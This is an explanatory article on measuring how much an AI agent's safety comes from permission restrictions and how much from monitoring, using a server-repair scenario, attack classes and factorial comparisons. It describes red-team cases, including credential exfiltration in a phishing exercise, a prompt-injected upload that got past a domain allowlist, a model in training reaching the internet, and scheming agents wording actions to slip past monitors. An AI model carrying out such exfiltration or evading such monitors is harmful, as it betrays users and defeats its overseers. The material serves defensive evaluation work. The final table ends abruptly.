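# Measuring How Much Safety Comes from Restricting an AI Agent's Permissions and How Much from Monitoring It

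## What the evaluation has to separate

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools and using each result to choose its next action. Many agents work in a shell, a text interface for running commands on a computer, which can give them access to nearly everything on the machine. Operators therefore add safeguards. Some restrict the agent's permissions, for example by blocking access to files, network addresses or passwords. Others rely on monitoring, in which a person or a second model reviews the agent's actions and can stop them. Deployments usually combine the two, so a test of the whole deployment measures only their combined effect. Measuring how much each contributes to safety requires an experiment designed to separate them.

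Suppose a company's web server has started returning errors, and an operator asks an agent to repair it. The agent reads the logs, finds a broken configuration file, edits it, installs a missing package and restarts the service, using perhaps thirty commands. The operator has limited the agent's network access to the one address that supplies packages. A second model reads each command before it runs and can block it. For the test, the evaluators have also told the agent to copy the database password to a machine outside the company while it works. When the run ends, the web server is working and the password has not left the company.

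The "no harm" score has several possible explanations. The agent may have tried to send the password and been blocked by the network limit. The second model may have recognised the command and stopped it before it reached that limit. Either safeguard might have been enough on its own, in which case removing just one would not change the result. Or neither may have done anything, because the agent declined to attack, mistyped the address, or looked for the password in a file that did not exist.

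This is a practical problem as well as a logical one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports what happened to 94 harmful commands that the system under test ought to have denied:

| Outcome | Commands |
|---|---|
| Tool or shell layer refused | 57 |
| Approval layer refused | 4 |
| Agent itself refused | 5 |
| Command could not run in that installation | 10 |
| Command ran without effect | 11 |
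| Inconclusive | 2 |
| Command ran and took effect | 5 |

Of the 94 commands, 5 caused harm, the safeguards refused 61, and the other 28 did no harm for other or undetermined reasons. The study excludes those 28 and reports a rate of 5 in 66, or 7.6%. Counting only harm would give 5 in 94, or 5.3%, and would wrongly credit the safeguards with preventing harm in all 89 other cases.

### The terms of the test

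The agent in such a test is an *untrusted agent*, a capable AI system that the evaluators assume may be working against its operators, whether or not they believe it is. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) justify this assumption in *Airlock*, a design for isolating agents with hardware support. They argue that training and injection detectors make misbehaviour less likely but offer no deterministic guarantee, so it is safer to treat the agent as potentially malicious and enforce policy outside the software it runs in. Their threat model covers adversaries who control the agent from the start and those who take it over later through something it reads. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach to any code an agent executes. Both systems tested in that paper let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, access to the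 whole file system and outbound network access.

Two groups of people run the test. The *red team* plays the attacker, choosing the harm and planning how the agent should attempt it. The *blue team* chooses and sets the safeguards. In an *attack run*, the agent attempts the specified harm, usually alongside its ordinary task. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack runs in which that harm occurs. In an *honest run*, the agent does only its ordinary task. Without honest runs, a blue team could win by disconnecting the server and blocking every command, so evaluators report *usefulness*, the share of honest tasks completed, next to every attack figure. A *configuration* is one combination of safeguards switched on or off.

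A *permission restriction* (sometimes called an "affordance restriction") is a limit, enforced by something outside the model, on the files, network, credentials or commands an agent can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual restrictions in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with a partial view of the machine: a restricted file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials without an explicit grant. Telling the agent in its instructions to stay off the network is not a permission restriction, because it may change what the agent is inclined to do but doesn't block the connection.

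A *monitor* is a model, rule or person that checks the agent's actions and can block them or escalate them to someone else. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A *trusted monitor* is one that the evaluators assume will not collude with the agent. They need to justify that assumption, particularly if the monitor and the agent are similar models.

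*Resampling* means asking the agent for another version of the same step. The blue team can compare the new version with the first, because a planted command may not appear twice, or it can run the new version instead. Neither use changes the agent's permissions, so resampling belongs with monitoring rather than with restriction. Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring and resampling on multi-step shell tasks and reported far fewer successful attacks with a modest loss of usefulness.

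The line between restricting and monitoring is not always clear. A rule that refuses any command containing the name of a common download program looks like a restriction, but an agent can fetch the same file with a few lines of Python, so the rule has misses, as a monitor does. A firewall that drops all outgoing traffic blocks the download whichever program the agent uses. Evaluators have to classify each rule before the test and keep to that classification, or the separate figures for restriction and monitoring will not mean much.

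### Least privilege

The case for restricting permissions is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on multi-user computers, Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle of *least privilege*, a term security engineers still use. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to do the job. According to the tutorial's section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, a small set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can affect one another, which makes misuse less likely. When someone suspects misuse, there are also fewer programs to audit.

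Two other principles from the same list affect how far an evaluator can rely on a restriction. *Fail-safe defaults* means that access is denied unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a rule granting access tends to block access, which users soon complain about, while a mistake in a rule excluding access tends to allow it, which people may never notice in normal use. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A network limit that covers the agent's shell but misses a helper program the agent can call does not meet this condition.

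Applying least privilege to an agent is harder than applying it to an ordinary program. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The smallest sufficient permission is to open that issue and write in its comment box, with access to nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permissions change. A phone app's developer writes its permission list in advance, and others can check the code against it. An agent has no fixed code to check, and its task may be a single vague sentence.

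The difficulty is worse in the server repair because nobody knows which configuration file is broken until the agent has read the logs. The operator will probably grant write access to the whole configuration directory, which is more than the job turns out to need. An untrusted agent could therefore do some harm within its permissions, which the restriction would not prevent.

### Limiting what is possible and judging what happens

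A working restriction blocks the same actions whatever the agent intends. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example of why this is valuable. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher phished an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that read like routine set-up instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and post it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing anomalous to catch. Anthropic concludes that only restrictions in the environment work in this situation, either a block on the outgoing request or a file-system boundary around the credentials.

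Permission restrictions apply regardless of intent, which is also their weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could send traffic only to approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own programming interface. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could supply Claude with an attacker's access key for that interface and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network limit allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own design, Airlock, whose guarantee does not cover the intent behind an action that policy permits. Monitoring would not necessarily have filled this gap, since Anthropic thinks its model-level defences could not have helped against the Cowork attack either. Its engineers fixed the flaw with a narrower restriction, a proxy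 that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

Restrictions also fail outright, through bugs and bad configuration. In the study of 94 commands, the sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only on the disk volume that held the workspace, and one command escaped the sandbox through this gap. An attack that exploits such a flaw works every time until someone fixes it, so trying a different kind of attack may reveal much more about a restriction than repeating the same one a hundred times.

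A monitor judges each action and can be wrong in either direction. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic reports that the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks about 0.4% of benign commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. People also make mistakes. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and they gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them.

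The 17% can't be assumed to hold for an untrusted agent, because an overeager agent is not trying to get past the classifier and an untrusted one might be. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report on their own monitor, a reviewing agent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager cases and 99.3% of cases in the main prompt-injection categories, but they warn against relying on it to protect against a scheming model, which could word a harmful request so that it looks benign.

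A low miss rate per action does not guarantee a low attack success rate per run, because an agent may try many times. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a probabilistic check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. If an agent could try 100 times, and each try had an independent 1% chance of slipping through, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a sensible blue team ends the run long before the hundredth. Auto-review, for example, stops after repeated denials.

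Some monitors raise an alarm only after the action has run. Saltzer and Schroeder called this *compromise recording* and compared it to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the next user will see the damage. They doubted that the idea carried over to computers, where a clever attacker can erase the traces. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a more encouraging case. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached the live internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An evaluator should credit the monitor with early detection, but whether it also prevented harm depends on what the model could have done in those 18 minutes.

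The two kinds of safeguard can also depend on each other. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent saw the 720 that crossed the boundary and denied 7. A wider sandbox would leave the reviewer fewer actions to see, and removing the sandbox would, in this design, leave no boundary to trigger a review. A stronger restriction can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic found that the virtual machine enclosing Cowork shut out the security software that its customers use to watch their computers.

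### Who needs the separate figures

A developer needs separate measurements of restriction and monitoring to decide where to put effort. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, during which it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Work on containment and work on monitoring may well compete for the same engineers. If the network limit already stops every attack that a better monitor would catch, building that monitor will not lower the attack success rate. The developer might reasonably build it anyway as a backup in case the limit has bugs, but should know that this is its purpose.

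An assessor needs separate figures for permissions and monitoring to interpret a safety claim. Developers may present such claims in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that a monitor holds attack success to 2%, based on tests with the network closed. The low rate is partly due to the closed network, so the claim may be sound for that context but worthless for a customer who has to open the network. Without a figure for the monitor alone, the assessor cannot tell how much of the protection would remain.

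The operator's position is the most common and probably the least well served. Operators often loosen safeguards because they get in the way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" outside the sandbox, which comes close to having no sandbox, given what a Python program can do. Loosening can also be deliberate. Anthropic publishes a container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, reasoning that a tight perimeter permits lighter oversight. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual page for these controls in Codex, describes two separate settings. The sandbox mode governs what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy governs when it must stop and ask. A user can switch approvals off under any sandbox mode. An operator who plans to do that needs the attack success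 rate for the sandbox alone, while one who plans to keep approvals and open the network needs the rate measured with approvals on and the network open.

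## Sort the attacks by the permissions they need and the traces they leave

Closing the network stops all attacks that need it but no others. A monitor can stop only attacks that leave traces it can detect. Evaluators should therefore identify which permissions each attack in the test set needs and what traces it would leave, which sorts the attacks into four classes. They should do this before running any tests, because the number of attacks in each class largely determines which safeguard will look better.

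### Listing the permissions

Evaluators start by writing each harm as an outcome they can check after the run, such as "the database password has reached a machine outside the company". Then they list what the agent must be able to do to cause it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels at which a developer can define least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments passed to that tool (such as a recipient, a path or an amount), how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. The evaluators' list should go down to the finest level the operator can enforce. For example, "network access" is too coarse if the firewall can allow or block individual addresses.

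Most harms can happen in more than one way. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) reports that when an agent's built-in controls refused a harmful step, the model often tried another way to the same end. So evaluators should list every route they can think of, each as a set of permissions, and compare each set with the permissions that honest tasks need. If every route includes at least one permission that honest tasks can do without, the harm is *removable*, because the operator can close all the routes and keep all the useful work. If any route uses only permissions that honest tasks need, the harm is *task-bound*. Evaluators who overlook a route can mistake a task-bound harm for a removable one.

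Some harms need no tool, so restricting tool permissions can't prevent them. For example, an agent that is supposed to report its findings can report false ones. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules that allow or refuse each tool call, encountered this problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads (*prompt injection*). On the Slack tasks, the benchmark recorded a 10.5% attack success rate against one agent model, although no malicious call that would change anything had run. This can happen when the benchmark counts attacks that need only words in the agent's output, or calls that the agent attempted and the rules refused. Evaluators should put output-only harms in the task-bound group from the start.

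The safer way to find out which permissions honest tasks need is to remove a permission, run the tasks again, and see whether the agent still completes them. Logging the permissions used in honest runs can overestimate what the tasks require, because agents often take more than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a less privileged one would have been enough. In the server repair, for instance, an agent might read the logs from an administrator's shell when an ordinary account could read them. A record of that run would make administrator rights look necessary, and several removable harms would be wrongly classed as task-bound.

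The answer also depends on whether the operator sets permissions once for all tasks or separately for each. A set large enough for every task will usually exceed what any one of them requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing the set from the text of the task when someone assigns it. This would make many more harms removable, because an agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential that the system never supplied. But the right set is hard to determine, because the user who writes the task may know nothing about security, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, and *Authorization Architectures* warns that a manipulated prompt could be used to request broader permissions than the user intended. Evaluators should classify harms under the permissions that the operator will actually deploy, not those that a future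 scheme might provide.

### Recording what a monitor would receive

For each harm, evaluators also record what evidence would reach the monitor, which depends on where the monitor sits. Monitors that read only prompts and tool calls miss attacks that become visible only while a tool is running, according to *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a defence that checks a program's requests to the operating system. Its example is a malicious script that an agent starts with a harmless-looking command. Anthropic similarly says that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

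A harm is *visible* if a careful reader who knows the task could use the evidence to tell it from honest work in time to prevent it, and *hidden* otherwise. Evaluators have to judge visibility from the evidence rather than from what their own monitor caught, or the monitor would score perfectly on visible attacks by definition. To check whether an attack is visible, they can give a person one record from an attack run and one from an honest run, unlabelled and in the form the monitor would receive them. If the person can't tell which is which, a monitor given the same records probably can't either.

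The words "in time" matter because some monitors see an action only through its effects. *AgentBouncer* notes that such monitors react after an event by killing the whole process, which may be too late to prevent the attack and can also interrupt harmless work. A late reaction doesn't help against the theft of a password, which takes one message, but it may be good enough against a slow deletion of thousands of files, so evaluators can classify the two harms differently.

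### The four classes

Combining the two judgements gives four classes of attack. The table below applies them to the server repair, assuming a monitor that reads each command before it runs and an operator who can grant narrow permissions.

| Harm | Permission it needs | Does the repair need it? | What the monitor receives | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft: the password leaves the company | Traffic to an unapproved address | No | A command that sends a secret to a stranger | Removable and visible |
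| Data theft: the same, but the operator's own instructions include it | Traffic to an unapproved address | No | A step that matches the instructions | Removable and hidden |
| Destructive deletion of the backups | Write access to the backup disk | No | A command that deletes backups | Removable and visible |
| Destructive deletion of the live configuration | Write access to the configuration directory | Yes | A command that deletes the files under repair | Task-bound and visible |
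| Privilege change: a new administrator account | Full administrator rights | No | A command that creates an account | Removable and visible |
| Subtly wrong work: the server runs again with a weaker security setting | Write access to the configuration directory | Yes | An edit that looks like the repair | Task-bound and hidden |

Data theft and deletion each appear in two rows with different classes, so the type of harm alone does not determine its class. The class of the privilege change, creating an account, also depends on how narrowly the operator can grant permissions. The repair involves restarting a service, which often requires administrator rights. If the operator can grant the right to restart only that service, account creation is removable, but if the operator must grant either full rights or none, it is task-bound.

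For removable harms, the main question is whether the restriction works. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 1,350 trials on destructive deletion, in which a sandbox checked each deletion against the scope of an access token. No file outside that scope was deleted. The paper calls this a functional test of deterministic checks rather than an attack success rate, which seems right because the trials confirm that the rule works as designed.

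Restriction has the clearest advantage against harms that removing a permission would prevent and that leave few traces. A file boundary can block actions that a model fails to identify as harmful. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested the language models that drive the agent OpenClaw. They resisted 61% of attempts at credential theft and data exfiltration on average, but only 17% of attempts to make the agent reach outside its sandbox. The second figure rests on just three scenarios, but the paper offers a plausible explanation, which is that most of the models did not identify reaching for a file outside the workspace as malicious.

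Task-bound and hidden harms are the hardest to stop. *NOMOS* found that attackers could divert payments to payees the user already had on file, and that an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy forbade neither action. Models themselves also tend to let through harms that look mild. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two modes. In five of the eight combinations, the most successful attacks tampered with the user's workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks. The models were more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting infrastructure.

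### Two cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's two incidents are a good test of the table because the company explains why its defences missed each of them. The theft in the phishing exercise, which succeeded in 24 of 25 tries, is both removable and hidden. It is removable because it needed permission to read the credentials file and to send data to an unapproved address, neither of which honest tasks require. It is hidden because it looked like ordinary work to a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

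The attack was "hidden" from the kind of monitor Anthropic was using. A monitor that flagged any command sending credentials to an unknown address, regardless of who gave the instruction, might have stopped the transfer, but it would also have raised false alarms whenever a user had a good reason for one. Anthropic's conclusion that only limits on the environment work in this situation therefore applies to defences based on user intent, and may not extend to every monitor. The success rate of 24 out of 25 was also measured without those limits. Anthropic reports no second series with them switched on, so the exercise shows that the attack works but doesn't measure how much the limits help.

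The Cowork upload used an attacker's access key and went through Anthropic's API. Cowork cannot work without that API, so the harm was task-bound at the level of network addresses. It was also hidden, because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish the upload from any other customer's request. According to the table as it stood, neither restricting permissions nor monitoring should have helped, and neither did.

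Anthropic's fix moved the attack from task-bound to removable, because the new proxy checks the key as well as the address, and honest work never needs a stranger's key. Anthropic now suggests treating a list of approved domains as a grant of every function those domains offer. An evaluator's entry such as "access to this address" is therefore incomplete until someone lists what the address lets an agent do. An attack is also sometimes labeled "task-bound" only because the current restriction is coarse, so evaluators should note how finely they divided the permissions.

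### What happens when evaluators break results down by attack

Few studies use these four classes, but some report how well defences work against different kinds of attack, and the results differ widely. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection with two main checks. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where their arguments may come from. The authorisation check blocks any action the contract doesn't justify. The decoy check plants false values in the material the agent reads, in places where legitimate work would never pick them up, and blocks any action that contains one. The authorisation check resembles a permission restriction drawn up for each task, although a model makes some of its decisions, while the decoy check is closer to monitoring.

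The designers removed each check in turn and measured attack success on three benchmarks:

| Configuration | ASB-OPI: tools the task never needs | MCPTox: poisoned tool descriptions | SkillInject: poisoned skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.80% | 36.20% | 28.89% |
| Without the authorisation check | 57.60% | 4.15% | 2.22% |
| Without the decoy check | 0.00% | 6.45% | 3.33% |
| Full system | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.56% |

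On ASB-OPI, removing the authorisation check eliminated nearly all the protection, while removing the decoy check changed nothing. This is because the benchmark pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacker tools each, and the attacker always tries to get the agent to call a tool the task doesn't need. Every attack is therefore removable, and a check on what the task permits stops them all. Attacks picked up only 1.5% of the planted decoys, so the decoy check had little to detect.

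MCPTox's poisoned descriptions instead push the agent into misusing legitimate tools, sometimes just by altering an argument, so many of the attacks are closer to the task-bound classes. Removing either check raised attack success by only a few percentage points. Without the authorisation check, attack success was 4.15%, against 36.20% with no defence, so the decoy check and the system's recovery steps still stopped most attacks. The two checks overlap on this benchmark, so removing one at a time understates how much each can stop. SkillInject shows a similar pattern, but with only 180 cases, the difference between the two checks is just two successful attacks.

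The choice of benchmark can affect how rival defences compare, too. *APEX* also tested Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell data from instructions, and Progent, a form of privilege control that writes rules on tool calls for each task. On AgentDojo, where attacks misuse tools that the agent already has, Spotlighting let through 0.16% of attacks and Progent 0.64% (one and four of 629 cases), which is no real difference. On ASB-OPI, Progent was clearly better at stopping attacks, letting through 14.26% against Spotlighting's 51.13%, but it cut benign tasks completed from 88% to 53%. The benchmarks also word their injected instructions differently, so the kind of permission involved may not account for the whole gap.

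A safeguard can also get credit for stopping a class of attack that it was never meant to address. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) ran a fixed set of 17 attack probes against small programs that imitate language-model applications. The probes covered five of the ten categories in a list of risks from OWASP, a software-security community. One program had no defences. Another refused prompts that matched known attack phrases, and another had only "budget controls": a cap on output length, a list of approved models and a limit on requests per second. The last combined all of these defences with authentication for the list of tools and a filter that removed credentials from text. A scanner counted signs of vulnerable behaviour in each program.

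| OWASP category | No defences | Refusal filter only | Budget controls only | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Budget controls removed 34 findings in total, and the refusal filter removed 15. But Maiorano designed the budget controls to address only unbounded consumption, which accounts for 10 of those 34 findings. The other 24 disappeared because all the probes shared one connection, and the request limit cut off later probes before they could reveal anything. When Maiorano sent a separate set of 60 attack prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the budget controls blocked none of them and the refusal filter blocked 6. An operator who relied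 on the totals and later raised the request limit for busy customers would have reopened a leak without knowing that the limit had been blocking it. Evaluators can avoid this error by giving each attack its own session.

The refusal filter caught 6 of the 60 original prompts but only 5 of 300 after rewording. Rewording can change whether a word filter catches an attack but not which permissions the attack needs, so the "visible" label is generally less stable than the "removable" one. The same study offers only weak evidence about restriction. Excessive agency disappeared only when all defences were on. Maiorano credits authentication for the tool list, the control designed to prevent it, but no target had authentication alone. The targets were also imitations that gave identical answers on every run, so the exact counts matter less than how the request limit distorted them.

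More than half of attacks can fail without any safeguard acting on them. Han ran 900 attacks from one family against 15 pairings of a language model with an agent program, and sorted the outcomes by what decided them. The model refused outright in 50.1% of runs, and in another 13.8% it began the harmful work but stopped on its own. The agent program's controls, such as lists of permitted commands, blocked 9.1%, and the remaining 27.0% succeeded. Controls outside the model therefore stopped 82 of the 657 failed attacks, or about one in eight.

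The shares also varied widely between pairings of model and agent program. With one version of the attack, a model went along in all 20 runs inside one program, but the program intercepted the harm each time. Inside another program, the same attack on the same model succeeded in all 20 runs. Han's overall shares don't estimate what restrictions contribute in general, because the attacks were tuned to spread results across the four outcomes. Han also deliberately gave every authenticated sender the same access, since refusals at the point of entry would not have fitted the scheme. Restrictions would probably have accounted for a larger share in a test with tiers of access.

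### Why the mix of classes decides the comparison

The effect of the mix is easiest to see with ideal safeguards. Imagine a restriction that stops every removable attack and nothing else, and a monitor that stops every visible attack and nothing else. Both stop the attacks that are removable and visible, and neither stops those that are task-bound and hidden. The comparison therefore rests entirely on the remaining two classes, and the restriction's lead over the monitor, in percentage points of attack success, is:

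(share of attacks that are removable and hidden × their success rate without safeguards) − (share of attacks that are task-bound and visible × their success rate without safeguards)

If the two success rates are equal, restriction looks better than monitoring whenever the test set contains more attacks that are both removable and hidden than attacks that are both task-bound and visible. Whoever wrote the test set determined those numbers, often unintentionally. Real monitors miss some visible attacks and real restrictions have bugs. Accounting for these failures complicates the calculation, but the result still depends just as much on the mix of attacks.

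Zhang and colleagues show how such a mix can arise by accident. They connected ten servers offering 122 tools to their agents and had a program generate 50 harmful requests from random selections of those servers. Data exfiltration made up 36% of the requests, because most of the servers could be used for it. Disruption of infrastructure made up 24%, because several of the servers managed cloud systems, and workspace tampering made up 16%. The proportions would have been different with more email tools and fewer cloud tools. The researchers tested no added defences, but if someone used their requests to compare a network limit with a monitor, the result would depend partly on these proportions.

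Evaluators should report attack success separately for each class of attack and each configuration, along with the number of attack runs behind each figure. An operator can then combine the figures using weights that suit its own deployment. A single average is especially risky with an untrusted agent, because the agent may be able to choose its attack, and its best choice would be the class that the safeguards cover worst. If a report gives an average, it should state the weights.

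Evaluators should also publish the permissions and evidence they listed for each harm, so that others can dispute the sorting. The list can reveal errors during testing too. With the right restriction switched on, no attack aimed at a removable harm should succeed. If one does, either the restriction is broken or the list is missing a route, and the evaluators can find out which before they calculate anything.

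## Compare every combination of safeguards and divide the credit

After sorting the attacks, evaluators run all of them under every combination of safeguards, which statisticians call a *full factorial design*. Two safeguards give four configurations: neither, restriction only, monitoring only, and both. Evaluators need the configuration with neither, even though nobody would deploy it, to measure how often the agent can carry out the attacks at all. Without that baseline, they would credit the safeguards with stopping attacks that the model refused or abandoned, which made up nearly two-thirds of Han's 900 runs. They also have to measure the configuration with both, because they can't work out its attack success rate from the other three.

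Adding resampling as a third factor gives eight configurations: none of the three, each one alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. Every further safeguard doubles the number. Switching the safeguards on one after another takes fewer runs, but it shows what each one adds only in that order. Evaluators should use the same attacks, ordinary tasks, model settings and scoring throughout, and include honest runs in every configuration. The blue team also has to decide in advance what resampling does when no monitor is on to compare the two versions of a step. For example, the agent could run the second version.

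### A worked example

Suppose evaluators of the server-repair agent write 200 attacks, 50 in each of the four classes, and run each attack once in every configuration. The table gives invented counts of successful attacks.

| Class (50 attacks each) | Neither | Restriction only | Monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable and visible | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Removable and hidden | 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
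| Task-bound and visible | 40 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Task-bound and hidden | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Total successes | 160 | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

Ten attacks in each class fail even without safeguards, because the agent makes mistakes. The restriction stops every removable attack and none of the others. The monitor stops 35 of the 40 attacks that would have succeeded without safeguards in each visible class, and 15 of the 40 in each hidden class. The hidden-class result is odd if a careful reader couldn't tell those attacks from honest work. A monitor might stop them by blocking many unusual commands, harmful or not, and the honest runs would show how much useful work this prevents.

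A safeguard's *contribution alone* is the fall in attack success from adding it to an unprotected system. Its *contribution when added last* is the fall from adding it when all the others are already on. In percentage points:

| | Contribution alone | Contribution when added last |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 80 − 40 = 40 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Monitoring | 80 − 30 = 50 | 40 − 15 = 25 |

An operator who drops the restriction but keeps the monitor would lose 15 points of protection. If the monitor might fail, the more relevant figure is the 40 points of protection that the restriction would still provide on its own.

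The *interaction* is the joint effect of the two safeguards minus the sum of their separate effects. Here the joint effect is 80 − 15 = 65 points and the separate effects add up to 40 + 50 = 90, so the interaction is −25 points. Subtracting either safeguard's effect when used alone from its effect when added last gives the same number (15 − 40, or 25 − 50). A negative interaction means that the safeguards overlap, and a positive one means that each does more when the other is present.

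### Splitting the joint effect

Neither column of contributions adds up to the 65 points that the safeguards achieve together. The contributions alone come to 90, and the contributions when added last come to 40. The *Shapley value* gives shares that do add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Evaluators list every order in which they could have switched the safeguards on, note how far each one lowers attack success at its turn, and take the average:

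| Order | Credit to restriction | Credit to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, then monitoring | 40 | 25 |
| Monitoring, then restriction | 15 | 50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 27.5 | 37.5 |

With three safeguards there are six possible orders. Monitoring comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle once after restriction and once after resampling. Its share is therefore:

1/3 × (contribution alone) + 1/6 × (contribution beside restriction) + 1/6 × (contribution beside resampling) + 1/3 × (contribution when added last)

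Shapley values are useful for summarising a test, but they don't predict the effect of any particular change. Removing the restriction in the example raises attack success by 15 points, and no decision the operator could make would change it by exactly 27.5. The average also gives equal weight to every order, including those that involve configurations an operator would never consider, such as running the agent with no sandbox. Evaluators who report Shapley values should include the rates for all the configurations beside them.

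The shares also depend on the mix of attacks, so it's better to calculate them for each class first:

| Class | Restriction's share | Monitoring's share |
|---|---|---|
| Removable and visible | 45 | 35 |
| Removable and hidden | 65 | 15 |
| Task-bound and visible | 0 | 70 |
| Task-bound and hidden | 0 | 30 |

Because the classes are the same size, the overall shares of 27.5 and 37.5 are simple averages of these columns. If most of the attacks were removable, restriction would get the larger share.

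### Why the overlap depends on the scale

An interaction of −25 points may look like evidence that the safeguards duplicate each other. But a comparison of ratios gives a different impression. Restriction cuts attack success from 80% to 40%, which multiplies it by 0.5. Monitoring cuts it from 80% to 30%, which multiplies it by 0.375. If the two safeguards work independently, the multipliers should combine:

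0.8 × 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.15

This equals the rate with both safeguards in place. In the same data, the safeguards overlap by 25 points on the additive scale but are independent on the ratio scale.

The counts explain how this is possible. The monitor alone stops 100 attacks, of which 50 are removable ones that the restriction would stop too. Those 50 attacks are a quarter of the 200, which accounts for the 25 points. Two independent safeguards will always overlap in this way if both of them work, because some attacks will run into both and each attack can only fail once. In general, the interaction between independent safeguards is:

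−(success rate with neither) × (fraction that restriction stops) × (fraction that monitoring stops)

In the example this is −0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625, or −0.25. A negative interaction is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is redundant. Before drawing that conclusion, evaluators should compare the measured rate with both safeguards in place to the rate expected if they worked independently. The additive scale is still right for counting the incidents a safeguard would prevent, but the ratio scale is better for finding out whether two safeguards tend to miss the same attacks.

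A safeguard can be essential even when it largely overlaps with others. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a layer of checks between a language model and a business application. When they disabled the layer's protections, the application's own permission checks still caught most of the unsafe actions. But two changes to the wrong record got through, because the user was allowed to make such changes and the requests were correctly formed. Only the new layer's steps for clarifying and confirming a request could have caught them. The study's 25 trials are too few to show how common such errors are. Still, measuring only how much the layer improves overall safety when added last would make it look minor, even though it was the only defence against one kind of failure.

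### When safeguards miss the same attacks

The worked example matches independence because half of the removable attacks and half of the task-bound attacks are visible. The monitor therefore does equally well against the attacks that the restriction stops and those that it lets through. The next table shows how changing only the number of attacks in each class breaks this balance, even though each safeguard is as successful against each class as before.

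| Removable and visible | Removable and hidden | Task-bound and visible | Task-bound and hidden | Neither | Restriction only | Monitoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
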